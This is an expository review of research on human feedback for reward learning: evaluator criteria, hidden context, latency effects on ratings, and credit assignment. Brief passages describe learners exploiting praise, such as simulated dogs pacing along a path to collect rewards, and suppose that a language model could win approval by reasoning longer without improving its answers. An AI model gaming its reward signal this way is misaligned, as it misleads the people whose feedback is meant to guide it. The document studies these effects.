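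Ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if every remaining candidate leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the kitchen speaker's short answers are always its fast ones. It should then give short answers whether people like brevity or speed. If a new chip makes the long answers fast too, the two criteria no longer lead to the same behaviour, and the old button presses don't show which one people had in mind. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited demonstrations or comparisons, assuming that the learner has the right model of how people produce them. They also proved that this problem can be severe for demonstrations. If the new environment works differently from the old one, the data may leave the learned reward almost unconstrained.

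Comparisons do not escape the problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in quality that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is a default leaning, for instance towards a familiar format. The data reveal only the total. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good or that an important difference is hard to notice. If people have a steady taste for concise answers, the fitted reward absorbs it without any sign of a poor fit.

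The time people take to choose can give a learner some information about how much two options differ. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who picked which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the time taken contained 0.035 bits. That is still very little per choice, and judging angles is simpler than judging answers.

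### Pooling evaluators who use different criteria

The probability λ can describe either one evaluator who changes criterion from press to press or a crowd in which a fraction λ always judges timing and the rest always judge content. The learner receives the same mixture of presses in both cases, so all the calculations above also apply to crowds.

A learner trained on single approve-or-disapprove presses optimises the share of evaluators who would approve. This ignores strength of feeling, because someone who is mildly satisfied presses the same button as someone who is delighted. If evaluators instead gave numerical ratings that measured their satisfaction, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover their average satisfaction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this and shows that learning from comparisons works differently.

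Hidden context is anything that affects people's judgements but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the evaluator was or which criterion they applied. A standard reward model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. When there is hidden context, this procedure ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses.

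Suppose the kitchen speaker has three ways of answering the egg question. The quick answer is immediate but rough. The careful answer takes two seconds and is accurate. The clumsy answer takes four seconds and contains a small mistake. Six out of ten evaluators judge speed and rank the answers, from best to worst, quick, careful, clumsy. The other four judge accuracy and rank them careful, clumsy, quick.

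| Response | Wins against quick | Wins against careful | Wins against clumsy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner ranks the careful answer first, although most evaluators prefer the quick one. Without the clumsy answer, the quick one would win by 60 to 40. Which of these two the learner favours therefore depends on whether the clumsy answer is included, even though nobody prefers it to the careful one. A designer could change what the learner learns by adding a few more bad, slow answers to the comparison, without changing any evaluator's opinion.

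Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain why with a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their observed averages. They add that many projects first reduce each pair to its majority verdict. The fit then ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win, so this data-cleaning choice changes the top-ranked response from the accurate answer back to the quick one.

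The Borda result applies only to comparisons and assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response its own score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking agrees with average satisfaction if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. This matches the first case of the worked example, where timing affected both actions equally. Without that condition, no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone. Suppose half of one crowd values a response at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1, while half of another crowd values it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both crowds, the response wins half the time against an alternative that everyone values at 0.

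In one dataset from Anthropic, the hidden context is the criterion that crowdworkers applied. They judged one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both parts gets no label showing which criterion was used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful response higher in 3.7 percent of pairs, compared with 25.1 percent for a model trained on both parts.

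A mixture of voters can also be detectable in the data. In Xing's analysis of 15,001 public votes between pairs of chatbots, no single set of scores could account for all the win rates. But the mismatch was small, and uneven attention could have caused it just as well as a mixture of voters.

### Assuming the wrong kind of evaluator

Since presses cannot identify the criterion, any method that interprets them has to assume something about the evaluator. Griffith and colleagues' formula, for instance, treats every press as a judgement of content that is right with probability *C*. The formula is sound when that assumption holds, but the third evaluator in the worked example does not fit it and approves the wrong action 54 times in 100. With *C* = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds that an action is correct by four, and each disapproval divides them by four. The wrong action's surplus of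 eight approvals therefore gives odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to one, that it is correct. The correct action, with a surplus of four, gets only 256 to one.

Research on inferring what people want from their actions suggests that a learner's wrong assumptions about how people choose can matter more than human error. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew how a person was irrational with learners that assumed everyone is rational apart from random slips. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a better one lay beyond their planning horizon. The learner that assumed rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much.

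*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a wrong model of the person can distort the reward a learner infers. Its results concern demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, and do not automatically apply to approve-or-disapprove presses or comparisons. The first result is that, when actions vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small difference between the person and the learner's model can produce an error in the inferred reward that is, in squared distance, more than half the largest possible error. The proof relies on an unlikely case, in which the person's behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

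The second result excludes such people by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/*c* times the average error in the model of the person, where *c* measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. A more accurate model therefore lowers this limit. The assumption held for many of the biases that Hong and colleagues simulated, but they also give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

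Single presses have a similar weak point, which the worked example makes visible. Suppose the designer knows λ, has an estimate of an action's timing rate *t*, and observes the approval rate *p*. The estimated chance that the action passes on content is then

(*p* − λ*t*)/(1 − λ)

An error in *t* produces an error in the answer that is λ/(1 − λ) times as large, where λ is the fraction of the time the evaluator judges timing. An error of five percentage points in *t* therefore produces a five-point error in the answer if the evaluator judges timing half the time, and a 45-point error if they judge it nine times in ten.

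## Experiments on what people reward when they choose their own criteria

The worked example used invented criteria. To find out which criteria people choose themselves, researchers need a task in which two sensible criteria lead to different verdicts. The card game Set provides such a task.

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 36 people scored a robot playing the card game Set. The cards vary in the number, shape, colour and fill of their symbols, with three possible values for each. Three cards form a set if, on each of these four dimensions, they are all alike or all different. On each board, the robot had to find the only set among 12 cards. Participants first searched for the set themselves and then saw the answer highlighted on their own screen. The robot then picked three cards, a sound indicated whether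 it was right, and the participant typed a score from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Participants knew that their scores would later help the robot learn the game, but the researchers did not tell them how to decide on a score.

The robot followed a script, so everyone scored the same 34 moves, eight of which were successful. Participants gave the successes nearly identical scores, with a mean of 9.87 and a standard deviation of 0.58, while the failures had a mean of 4.20 and a standard deviation of 2.36. The wider spread could partly reflect differences between the moves, since some failures came closer to a set than others, but participants also disagreed about what counted as "closer".

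### Two ways to count a near miss

One way to measure a near miss is to count how many of the three chosen cards belong to the solution (*c*). Another is to count the dimensions on which the chosen cards obey the rule (*f*). For each participant, the researchers found the weights that best predicted the scores:

score = *a* + β_c × *c* + β_f × *f*

Nine people gave detectable weight only to the cards, seven only to the rule, and 20 to both. In interviews after the session, participants explained their scores in ways that matched these weights. Few studies of this kind compare the criteria inferred from people's scores with their own explanations, as this one did.

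The choice of moves also makes the inference more credible. Across the 26 failed moves, *c* and *f* were almost unrelated (correlation 0.09), so a person who cared about one would not appear to care about the other by accident. But "only the cards" means that the weight on the rule was too small to detect in 34 scores, and it may not have been zero. The equation accounted for 84 percent of the variation in an average participant's scores, but much of that probably comes from the jump between failure and success, which alone accounts for about 57 percent of the variation over all participants.

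Suppose the solution on one board is the cards with one, two and three solid red ovals. The robot picks the first two of these and a card with one striped green diamond. Two of its three cards are right, but the selection breaks every part of the rule because on each dimension two cards match and the third differs. Suppose also that two people rate the move with a "good" and a "bad" button instead of the ten-point scale, and that each approves any move that gets at least halfway by their own measure. The person who counts correct cards presses "good", and the person who counts dimensions that follow the rule presses "bad". The table shows this move and three others from the robot's script.

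| Cards from the solution | Dimensions that obey the rule | Person who counts cards | Person who counts dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | Good | Bad |
| 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 | Bad | Good |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | Good | Good |
| 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | Bad | Bad |

Over the whole script, these two people would press opposite buttons on 14 of the 26 failed moves. Yet both would pass any test of consistency, and both want the robot to find sets. Their disagreement depends on the assumed halfway cutoff. If both people saved "good" for actual sets, they would agree on every move, but the robot would learn nothing from its failures.

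Neither criterion is clearly a mistake, because the robot could learn to improve on both measures and the designers had not said which kind of near miss they preferred. This omission is the specification gap, and each participant filled it in their own way.

### How well each person's scores taught

In principle, the choice of measure should not matter much. A correct set has the highest possible value of both *c* and *f*, and no other move reaches either maximum. So as long as neither weight is negative, a learner that predicted a person's scores perfectly would choose the right cards, whichever measure that person used.

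In simulations, networks trained on different people's scores varied widely in how well they learned to play Set. Thirty-four scores are far too few to train a neural network to play the game, so Georgiou and colleagues used each person's fitted equation to score ten million random boards, each with one move. They reduced the boards to eight cards and trained a separate network on each person's scores. They then had each network rate every possible move on 1,000 new boards and checked whether its top-rated move was the set. Guessing would succeed on 1.8 percent of boards, since there are 56 ways to pick three cards from eight. The networks averaged 62.9 percent but ranged from 3.2 to 100 percent. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that average, so many of the networks must have either mastered the game or barely learned it.

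Familiarity with machine learning, AI or Set did not make participants significantly better teachers. Georgiou and colleagues do not report whether counting cards or counting dimensions worked better. The differences may arise because some criteria are harder for a network to reconstruct. It can work out how many dimensions obey the rule from the three chosen cards alone, but to count how many of those cards belong to the solution, it must first find the solution, which participants could see highlighted. If so, feedback based on a sensible and consistent criterion can still be ineffective for teaching because the criterion relies on something the evaluator can see but the learner has to discover.

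These networks learned from equations rather than from people. Real participants would also make mistakes, change their minds and perhaps apply a criterion that the researchers had not thought of.

### Two buttons or eleven numbers

The Set example might suggest that evaluators should have a finer scale than "good" and "bad". Yu and colleagues tested this in their study of the button-pressing robot arm. One group of 45 people judged the clips as good or bad, and another 45 rated the same clips from 0 to 10. Both groups saw each clip twice.

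People using the 11-point scale gave a clip exactly the same number only 25.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.3 percent for the two buttons. These figures are not directly comparable, because random answers would match half the time with two buttons but only one time in 11 on the longer scale. If ratings within two points count as a match, agreement on the longer scale rises to 77.7 percent, compared with about 40 percent for random ratings spread evenly over the scale. The longer scale therefore did not make people much less consistent, but it did make small changes visible.

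Some of the inconsistency was a drift in one direction, as many evaluators changed their standard within half an hour. Although the clips were the same in both halves, 74 of the 90 participants gave noticeably different feedback on average in the second, and 48 of them had become more generous. Yu and colleagues suggest this happened because people expected the robot to do well at such a simple task.

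The longer scale also revealed more differences between people. A typical participant's ratings differed significantly from those of 84 percent of the others, compared with 58 percent when participants used the two buttons. But one person's 7 may be another's 5, so this does not show that people were judging different aspects of the movement. Yu and colleagues measured how consistently people rated the clips and did not try to identify their criteria.

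The extra numbers helped the robots only after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale. The researchers measured performance as a total reward between −50 and 14. Robots trained on the raw ratings averaged about 0.9 points less than robots trained with two buttons, "good" and "bad". The researchers then applied a filter that sorts each person's ratings into a high group and a low group, labels them positive and negative, and gives more weight to the clearer cases. Robots trained on the filtered ratings averaged 4.2 points more than those trained with two buttons. A finer scale can therefore provide useful information about how strongly someone approves, but not about what they approve of.

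### Praise for being in the right place

In Set, people differed over which features of a move to count. The virtual-dog trainers described earlier differed on a more basic point, whether to judge the dog's move or the tile it ended up on. In their 2019 article, Ho and colleagues analysed how 39 people had responded to 24 dogs, each of which made one of the possible moves on a grid of nine tiles. Fifteen people mostly praised moves towards the goal and punished the others. Sixteen judged the tile, so they praised the dog for stepping onto the path even if it was walking away from the goal.

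Most of the 16 understood the task, since only five failed to mention going to the house when they described the goal beforehand. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest, or expected the dog to understand that path tiles are good in general. The researchers inferred these styles by grouping similar patterns of feedback, and the group sizes depend somewhat on the method. In their 2015 analysis of the same data, Ho and colleagues had measured similarity differently and put 17 people in each group.

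Rewarding a place is riskier than rewarding a move if the learner treats praise as a quantity to maximise. Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for every step onto the path and 1 for entering the house, and a day's training ends after ten steps or when the dog goes inside. A dog that walks straight to the house takes four steps and earns 2.5, while one that walks back and forth along the path for ten steps earns 5. In a follow-up with 80 participants, 55 gave positive feedback for both directions of some step along the path, so they would reward a dog for walking back and forth.

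The researchers wondered whether the mixture of responses had confused people, since a biscuit is a reward in itself while "good dog" is closer to a comment. So in the follow-up, half the participants could use only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other half could use only words. This made no detectable difference. At least one loop that a dog could exploit was created by 36 of the 40 people using physical responses and 35 of the 40 using words.

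A trainer might still correct the problem after seeing a dog pace up and down, so Ho and colleagues had 180 people train dogs that learned from their feedback. Some dogs maximised reward, and others treated feedback as a sign of which moves were correct. After ten days of training, both kinds stayed on the path about equally well, but only the second kind consistently went into the house. People who saw their dog exploit the praise did not reduce their praise any more than the others did. The reward-maximising dogs learned the task from a simulated trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, so the task was not too hard for them. The same pattern appeared when the researchers removed the dogs' random exploration and when they presented the learners as preschool children.

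People eventually reduce their praise. In another experiment, 41 people watched a dog perform the route perfectly for seven days in a row. When the dog then walked the six-step loop through the garden, their feedback for the loop totaled 0.19 on average, which was not distinguishable from zero. They still praised the correct steps, though, and other loops may still have earned positive total feedback.

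*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) explains why this way of teaching works between people. A child who understands praise as information about which actions lead to good results can keep doing the right thing after the parent leaves, while a learner that acts only for praise has no reason to continue. That learner's teacher also has to punish every step backwards enough to cancel the praise for the next step forwards, and the number of these corrections grows with the size of the task.

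### Rewards for what should happen next

People sometimes use a button press to tell the learner what to do next, although all the readings so far assume that it refers to something the learner has already done. In a 2006 experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to guide Sophie's next action.

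The researchers tested this with a situation that allows only one interpretation. When Sophie is facing the shelf, a reward for an empty bowl on it cannot be praise for anything she has done with the bowl, because no correct sequence of steps includes leaving it there. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray in this way. For eight participants, fewer than half of the rewards attached to objects were for the object Sophie had used last. Many also said in interviews that they had tried to point her towards an object, which together with their behaviour is strong evidence of what they meant.

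Sophie's learning algorithm did not use the clicked object and credited every reward to her latest action. A reward of 1 raised the score of an untried action from 0 to 0.3. If she had just turned to face the shelf, a reward for the bowl did no harm, since turning was a useful step towards picking it up. But if she had just put the flour back on the shelf, the same reward made her more likely to do so again. Researchers had mostly studied credit assignment, the problem of deciding which action a piece of feedback refers to, for feedback that arrives late, but these rewards arrived before the action they referred to.

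Seventeen of the 18 participants nevertheless taught Sophie the task. They seem to have noticed what worked, because many stopped clicking on objects once they saw it made no difference. They also gave more feedback as training continued, although the researchers had expected less. Several said they had realized their messages were helping, even though Sophie did not react to them immediately. People can therefore adapt to a learner that misinterprets their feedback, at least when they can watch the results. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen*, a project page that lists a longer 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, adds that participants' strategies greatly affected how long the training took.

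### The performance they saw before

An evaluator's standard can also come from outside the task. Investors, for example, tend to find today's company earnings less impressive if yesterday's earnings news was surprisingly good, an error known as a contrast effect. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested whether the same happens when people rate software that plays video games. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and deliberately gave them no evaluation guidelines. Each person watched two recordings and rated each from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). The first recording showed a poor, moderate or excellent player, chosen at random, and the second always showed a moderately good one.

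In all three games (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people who had just watched a poor player rated the moderate player higher than the control group did, and people who had just watched an excellent player rated it lower. A small flaw in the comparison is that the control ratings were for the first recording people saw and the others were for the second, but order alone could not raise ratings in one group and lower them in the other.

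In most of the experiments, the researchers hid the game's score. When they showed it in Pong, people still overrated the moderate player after seeing a poor one, but seeing an excellent player first had a weaker effect that was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The contrast effect disappeared when the second player was almost fully trained, perhaps because people could see little difference between it and the excellent player.

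The researchers randomly assigned what people watched earlier, so the experiment showed that something other than the play being rated changed the ratings. It did not identify which aspects of the play people were judging. The learner has no control over what an evaluator watched earlier, so the effect resembles response latency in the Kyoto robot. But when an evaluator watches a single learner throughout its training, the earlier performances are the learner's own. One lucky game could make its next ordinary game look worse and earn it a "bad" that it would not otherwise have received.

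Even without a contrast, "average" meant different things in different games. The moderate players had all reached about half of the top score, but the control group rated the Breakout player 4.06 and the Pong player 2.63. If raters had been given only two buttons, with a cutoff at 3, these equally advanced players would usually have received opposite verdicts.

Ramesh and colleagues also report that contrast effects can reduce a learner's performance by up to 98 percent, a figure that comes from simulated trainers, not the participants' ratings. The simulated trainers gave smaller and smaller rewards as the learner broke its own records, which is one guess at how a contrast effect might develop over time. In Breakout, the average score fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or below whenever the rewards shrank exponentially, but it rose to 40.9 when they shrank linearly and only at the halfway point of training.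 In Beam Rider, one of the milder versions more than doubled the score. The simulations do not establish how much damage real evaluators would do.

### Approval for trying

People who teach machines also tend to give more positive rewards than negative ones. On average, 69.8 percent of Sophie's rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when she was still doing little right. Some told Thomaz and colleagues that she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on negative rewards because they seemed to have no effect on her. The experiment could not separate these explanations, but under either one, positive rewards partly reflect which feedback people thought would work, as well as how they judged the action.

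Generosity is harmless in the simple model with two actions if it applies equally to both, because it raises both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In a task with many steps, it can reward a learner for prolonging the task, as it did with the dogs on the path. Generosity also does harm if people are mainly generous about failures. For example, if evaluators approve 95 percent of good actions, and sympathy raises their approval of bad ones from 30 percent to 45 percent, the gap that drives learning shrinks from 65 percentage points to 50.

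A robot's appearance might encourage such sympathy. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) mounted a tablet on a robot and displayed either a face with large eyes set low, like a baby's, or a plainer one with small eyes set high. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. They rated the baby-like face cuter (4.0 against 2.79 out of 5) and gave the robot an average of 2.65 approvals for every disapproval when it had that face, compared with 1.71 when it had the plainer one. Some participants encouraged both robots or remarked that the robot "is trying his best".

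The difference in approval could easily be chance. Its *p*-value was 0.061 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.12 on the usual two-tailed test. Other things also varied. Each person saw a random selection of recordings, the robot's gripper broke for part of the study, and people gave whichever robot they met first a higher overall rating. Eggers and colleagues concede in their results that they cannot confidently support the hypothesis, but they still conclude that cuteness has a statistical impact on feedback. A larger study would also need to report approval separately for successful and failed attempts, because a cute face matters most to learning if it makes people forgive mistakes.

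## How the timing of a response changes its rating

The Kyoto researchers could only suspect that timing had affected their students' presses. More recent studies have varied the delay deliberately, mostly with chatbots.

### Two, nine or twenty seconds

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues studied 240 adults in the United States who worked with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person was randomly assigned to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. About half did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as helping someone choose between a promotion and a new job. After three tasks, they rated the chatbot's responses on seven qualities, each from 1 to 7.

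The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. The average usefulness rating rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, while the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either of the others. Delay had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness or fit with expectations. The effect of delay did not detectably depend on the type of task, although people rated the chatbot more useful for creation than for advice.

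Both effects are modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations between 2 and 9 seconds. Testing seven qualities also makes a chance finding more likely. After a standard correction for multiple tests, the effect on thoughtfulness is only just significant (uncorrected *p* = 0.007) and the effect on usefulness is not (uncorrected *p* = 0.028).

Only 27 percent of the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66 percent at 9 seconds and 82 percent at 20. The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed one how it had affected them. About 31 percent took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, 45 percent said it had made little or no difference, and 14 percent suspected a technical problem, such as a lost connection. These answers make the appearance of deliberation a plausible explanation for the higher ratings, but people may not know what influenced them, and someone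 who dismissed the delay as unimportant could still have given a higher rating because of it.

Unlike uninstructed evaluators, the participants had a questionnaire that named each quality they were to judge. The thoughtfulness item even asked whether responses "took the nuances of the task into account", which is a question about content. Naming a criterion therefore did not stop timing from affecting the ratings. Timing may affect some criteria less than others. A reader can check clarity in the text itself, but may judge thoughtfulness partly by how much effort the answer seems to have taken. That explanation fits the usefulness results less well, and timing could still have effects on the other qualities that are too small to detect with about 80 people per group.

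Participants wrote their own messages and GPT-4o answered each one afresh, so the wording of the answers varied across the three groups. The student newspaper WSN (2026) reported "identical output across conditions", but the university's own account, NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, more accurately refers to "the same kinds of responses". The delay may also have changed what people typed. Twelve participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said they had adapted, for instance by putting more information into each message to avoid another wait. A fuller request can produce a more thoughtful answer, so some of the increase in ratings may reflect a real difference in the answers. The number of messages did not differ detectably between groups, but that is little guide to how much each one contained. Asking other people to rate the same answers without the delays would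 separate the effect of waiting on the raters from any difference in the answers.

### From a questionnaire to a button

Participants gave one rating after three tasks, whereas a button is pressed after every response, so their ratings give only a rough idea of how delay would affect button presses. If people approve whenever their impression of a response exceeds some cutoff, and a longer delay raises that impression by 0.31 standard deviations, as it did for thoughtfulness, then delay would matter most for borderline responses. It would raise an approval rate of 50 percent to 62 percent, but a rate of 90 percent only to 94 percent.

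The calculation assumes that approval follows perceived thoughtfulness, which may be wrong. Someone who presses a button immediately after a 20-second wait may also be more irritated than someone who looks back on the whole session. Each participant experienced only one delay, while an evaluator of a real system usually sees both fast and slow responses and can compare them.

If the effect did carry over, it would create the opposite of the impatient evaluator's problem. A language model that can vary how long it reasons would earn more approval by reasoning longer, even when the extra time did not improve the answer.

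### When waiting lowers the rating

People who talk to a machine aloud seem much less tolerant of delay. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people held spoken conversations with nine characters in virtual reality. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds, and participants rated each character right after talking to it. When the characters gave no sign that they were preparing an answer, participants rated the slowest ones worse than the fastest on engagement, overall impression, discomfort, competence and willingness to talk again.

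At the end, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had replied after 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. If delay had made no difference, each speed would have received about 18 choices in each category. The researchers rotated the delays among the characters, so a few likeable characters cannot explain this.

In some conversations, the character filled the wait with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the longer delays seem shorter but did not detectably improve the ratings of competence or the other qualities, so an obvious sign of deliberation was not enough to make a delay an advantage. Speech may explain the contrast with Tan's results, since people usually answer each other in under a second in conversation. But Maslych's participants also experienced all three delays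 and rated each character separately, so the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Maslych's design is closer than Tan's to feedback on individual responses.

A vote between two answers is even closer to binary feedback. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *AI 聊天不只拚算力 模擬人類「打字停頓」滿意度翻倍*, describes research on votes from the French government's platform for comparing chatbots. According to the report, users favoured the answer that appeared gradually in 57 percent of decided votes and the one that appeared all at once in 29 percent. It does not explain the remaining 14 percent. The report presents this as evidence that slower can be better, but gradual text can also let people start reading sooner, so users could equally have preferred seeing the first word early. The report also says that when the wait doubled, the chance of a follow-up question fell by about 1.3 percentage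 points.

### The same delay, opposite effects

Whether a delay raises or lowers a rating can also depend on the person. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022), a chatbot answered 202 people's questions about mobile phone plans. The dialogue was the same for everyone, but the chatbot replied either instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Participants then rated its social presence, the feeling of warm human contact. The delay raised this rating among people who had never used a chatbot and lowered it among those who had.

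According to the researchers, people judge timing against what they expect. Novices expect a chat partner to need time to type, while experienced users expect a machine to answer immediately. The ratings fit this account, because the two groups rated the instant chatbot differently but gave the delayed one nearly the same score.

*The effects of response time on older and young adults’ interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025) found a similar split by age. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan chatted with a companion chatbot that replied either quickly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. (The quick replies took about 3 seconds according to the abstract, but under 0.1 seconds according to the methods section.) The table shows the average ratings in both studies, on 7-point scales.

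| Study and measure | Group | Fast | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and colleagues, social presence | Novices | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| | Experienced users | 4.25 | 3.74 |
| | Everyone | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| Wang and Lo, satisfaction | Aged 56–81 | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| | Aged 18–23 | 4.11 | 3.29 |
| | Everyone | 3.97 | 3.69 |

The fall in young people's satisfaction is about three times its standard error, but the rise among older people is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. Older people's intention to keep using the chatbot fell slightly with the delay, from 4.73 to 4.64. Wang and Lo's data therefore show that delay bothered young people more than older people, but not that older people prefer to wait. Social presence also differs from approval. In Gnewuch's study, the delay changed average intention to use the chatbot by less than 0.15 points in either group.

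An effect that changes direction from person to person would be harder to correct than a constant one. Suppose a delay lowers everyone's approval rate by 10 percentage points. A designer could show people the same answers at two speeds, measure the difference and adjust for it. With approval near 50 percent, about 200 presses at each speed would make the difference twice its standard error, and each press could come from a different person.

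If the delay lowered approval by 10 points for half the evaluators and raised it by 10 for the other half, the same test would find no average effect, much as Gnewuch's pooled scores of 3.71 and 3.76 suggest that delay hardly matters. To correct each person's presses, the designer would need about 400 presses from that person, or to know which trait determines the direction of the effect.

Such an effect cancels out only while the two groups are equally large and judge the same kinds of response. If novices gained experience until they made up a fifth of the evaluators, the average effect would become a loss of 6 points, although the system had not changed. Even with equal groups, experienced users might ask most of the programming questions. If those questions needed slow answers, the learner would receive too little approval for them. Using the same delay for everyone would remove the need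 to estimate these effects.

### When the press comes late

Evaluators take time to respond too. This delay rarely matters with a chatbot, because each button is usually attached to a particular answer. But a robot or game character keeps acting while the evaluator decides, so the learner has to infer from the timing of a press which action the evaluator was rating.

MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual lag at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In a robot-control experiment, *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) found a lag of about 0.66 seconds, or 20 of the system's time steps. *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020) notes that the lag varies with the teacher, the complexity of the environment and how ambiguous the action is.

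People can take longer to signal disapproval than approval. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues asked online workers to watch software move through a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. The software moved correctly 80 percent of the time. The table shows the results for people who labelled at least half of the moves.

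| Time between moves | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly | Delay after correct moves | Delay after wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 74.1% | 53.4% | 364 ms | 539 ms |
| 1.0 s | 69.8% | 52.6% | 290 ms | 451 ms |
| 0.5 s | 56.4% | 21.6% | 177 ms | 203 ms |

The reaction times in the last row are suspiciously short for people who had to judge a move before pressing. Some of these presses were probably late responses to the previous move. If the software moves every half second, a person who needs 539 milliseconds to disapprove of a wrong move will press 39 milliseconds after the next move. The press then looks like a very quick disapproval of that next move, even though the move is usually correct. An approval that takes 364 milliseconds still arrives in time. At this pace, late presses would therefore make good moves look disapproved more often than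 they made bad moves look approved.

*DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that binary feedback could harm a learner that assumed the feedback always came immediately. A learner that allowed for a range of delays succeeded, even when that range was wrong.

### How TAMER divides the credit

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a common way to allow for the lag between an action and a person's feedback. Its method, TAMER, learns to predict how a person will rate each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. When actions follow one another too quickly for a person to rate each one separately, TAMER divides the credit for each button press among several recent actions.

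The designer first chooses a probability density *f*(*x*) for the person's reaction delay *x*. If an action began *b* seconds before the press and ended *e* seconds before it, its share of the credit is the probability that the delay lies between those times:

credit = ∫ₑᵇ *f*(*x*) d*x*

Knox and Stone tested this way of dividing credit among recent actions on a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that every response delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If someone presses the disapproval key 0.1 seconds after the latest action began, that action receives none of the disapproval because it is too recent. The four actions before it receive about 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%, starting with the most recent.

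| Action began | Action ended | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s before the press | Still under way | 0% |
| 0.25 s before | 0.10 s before | 12.5% |
| 0.40 s before | 0.25 s before | 37.5% |
| 0.55 s before | 0.40 s before | 37.5% |
| 0.70 s before | 0.55 s before | 12.5% |

The learner mixes the features of these actions in the same proportions and predicts the press from the mixture. It then adjusts its model using the prediction error, so an action with a larger share affects the adjustment more.

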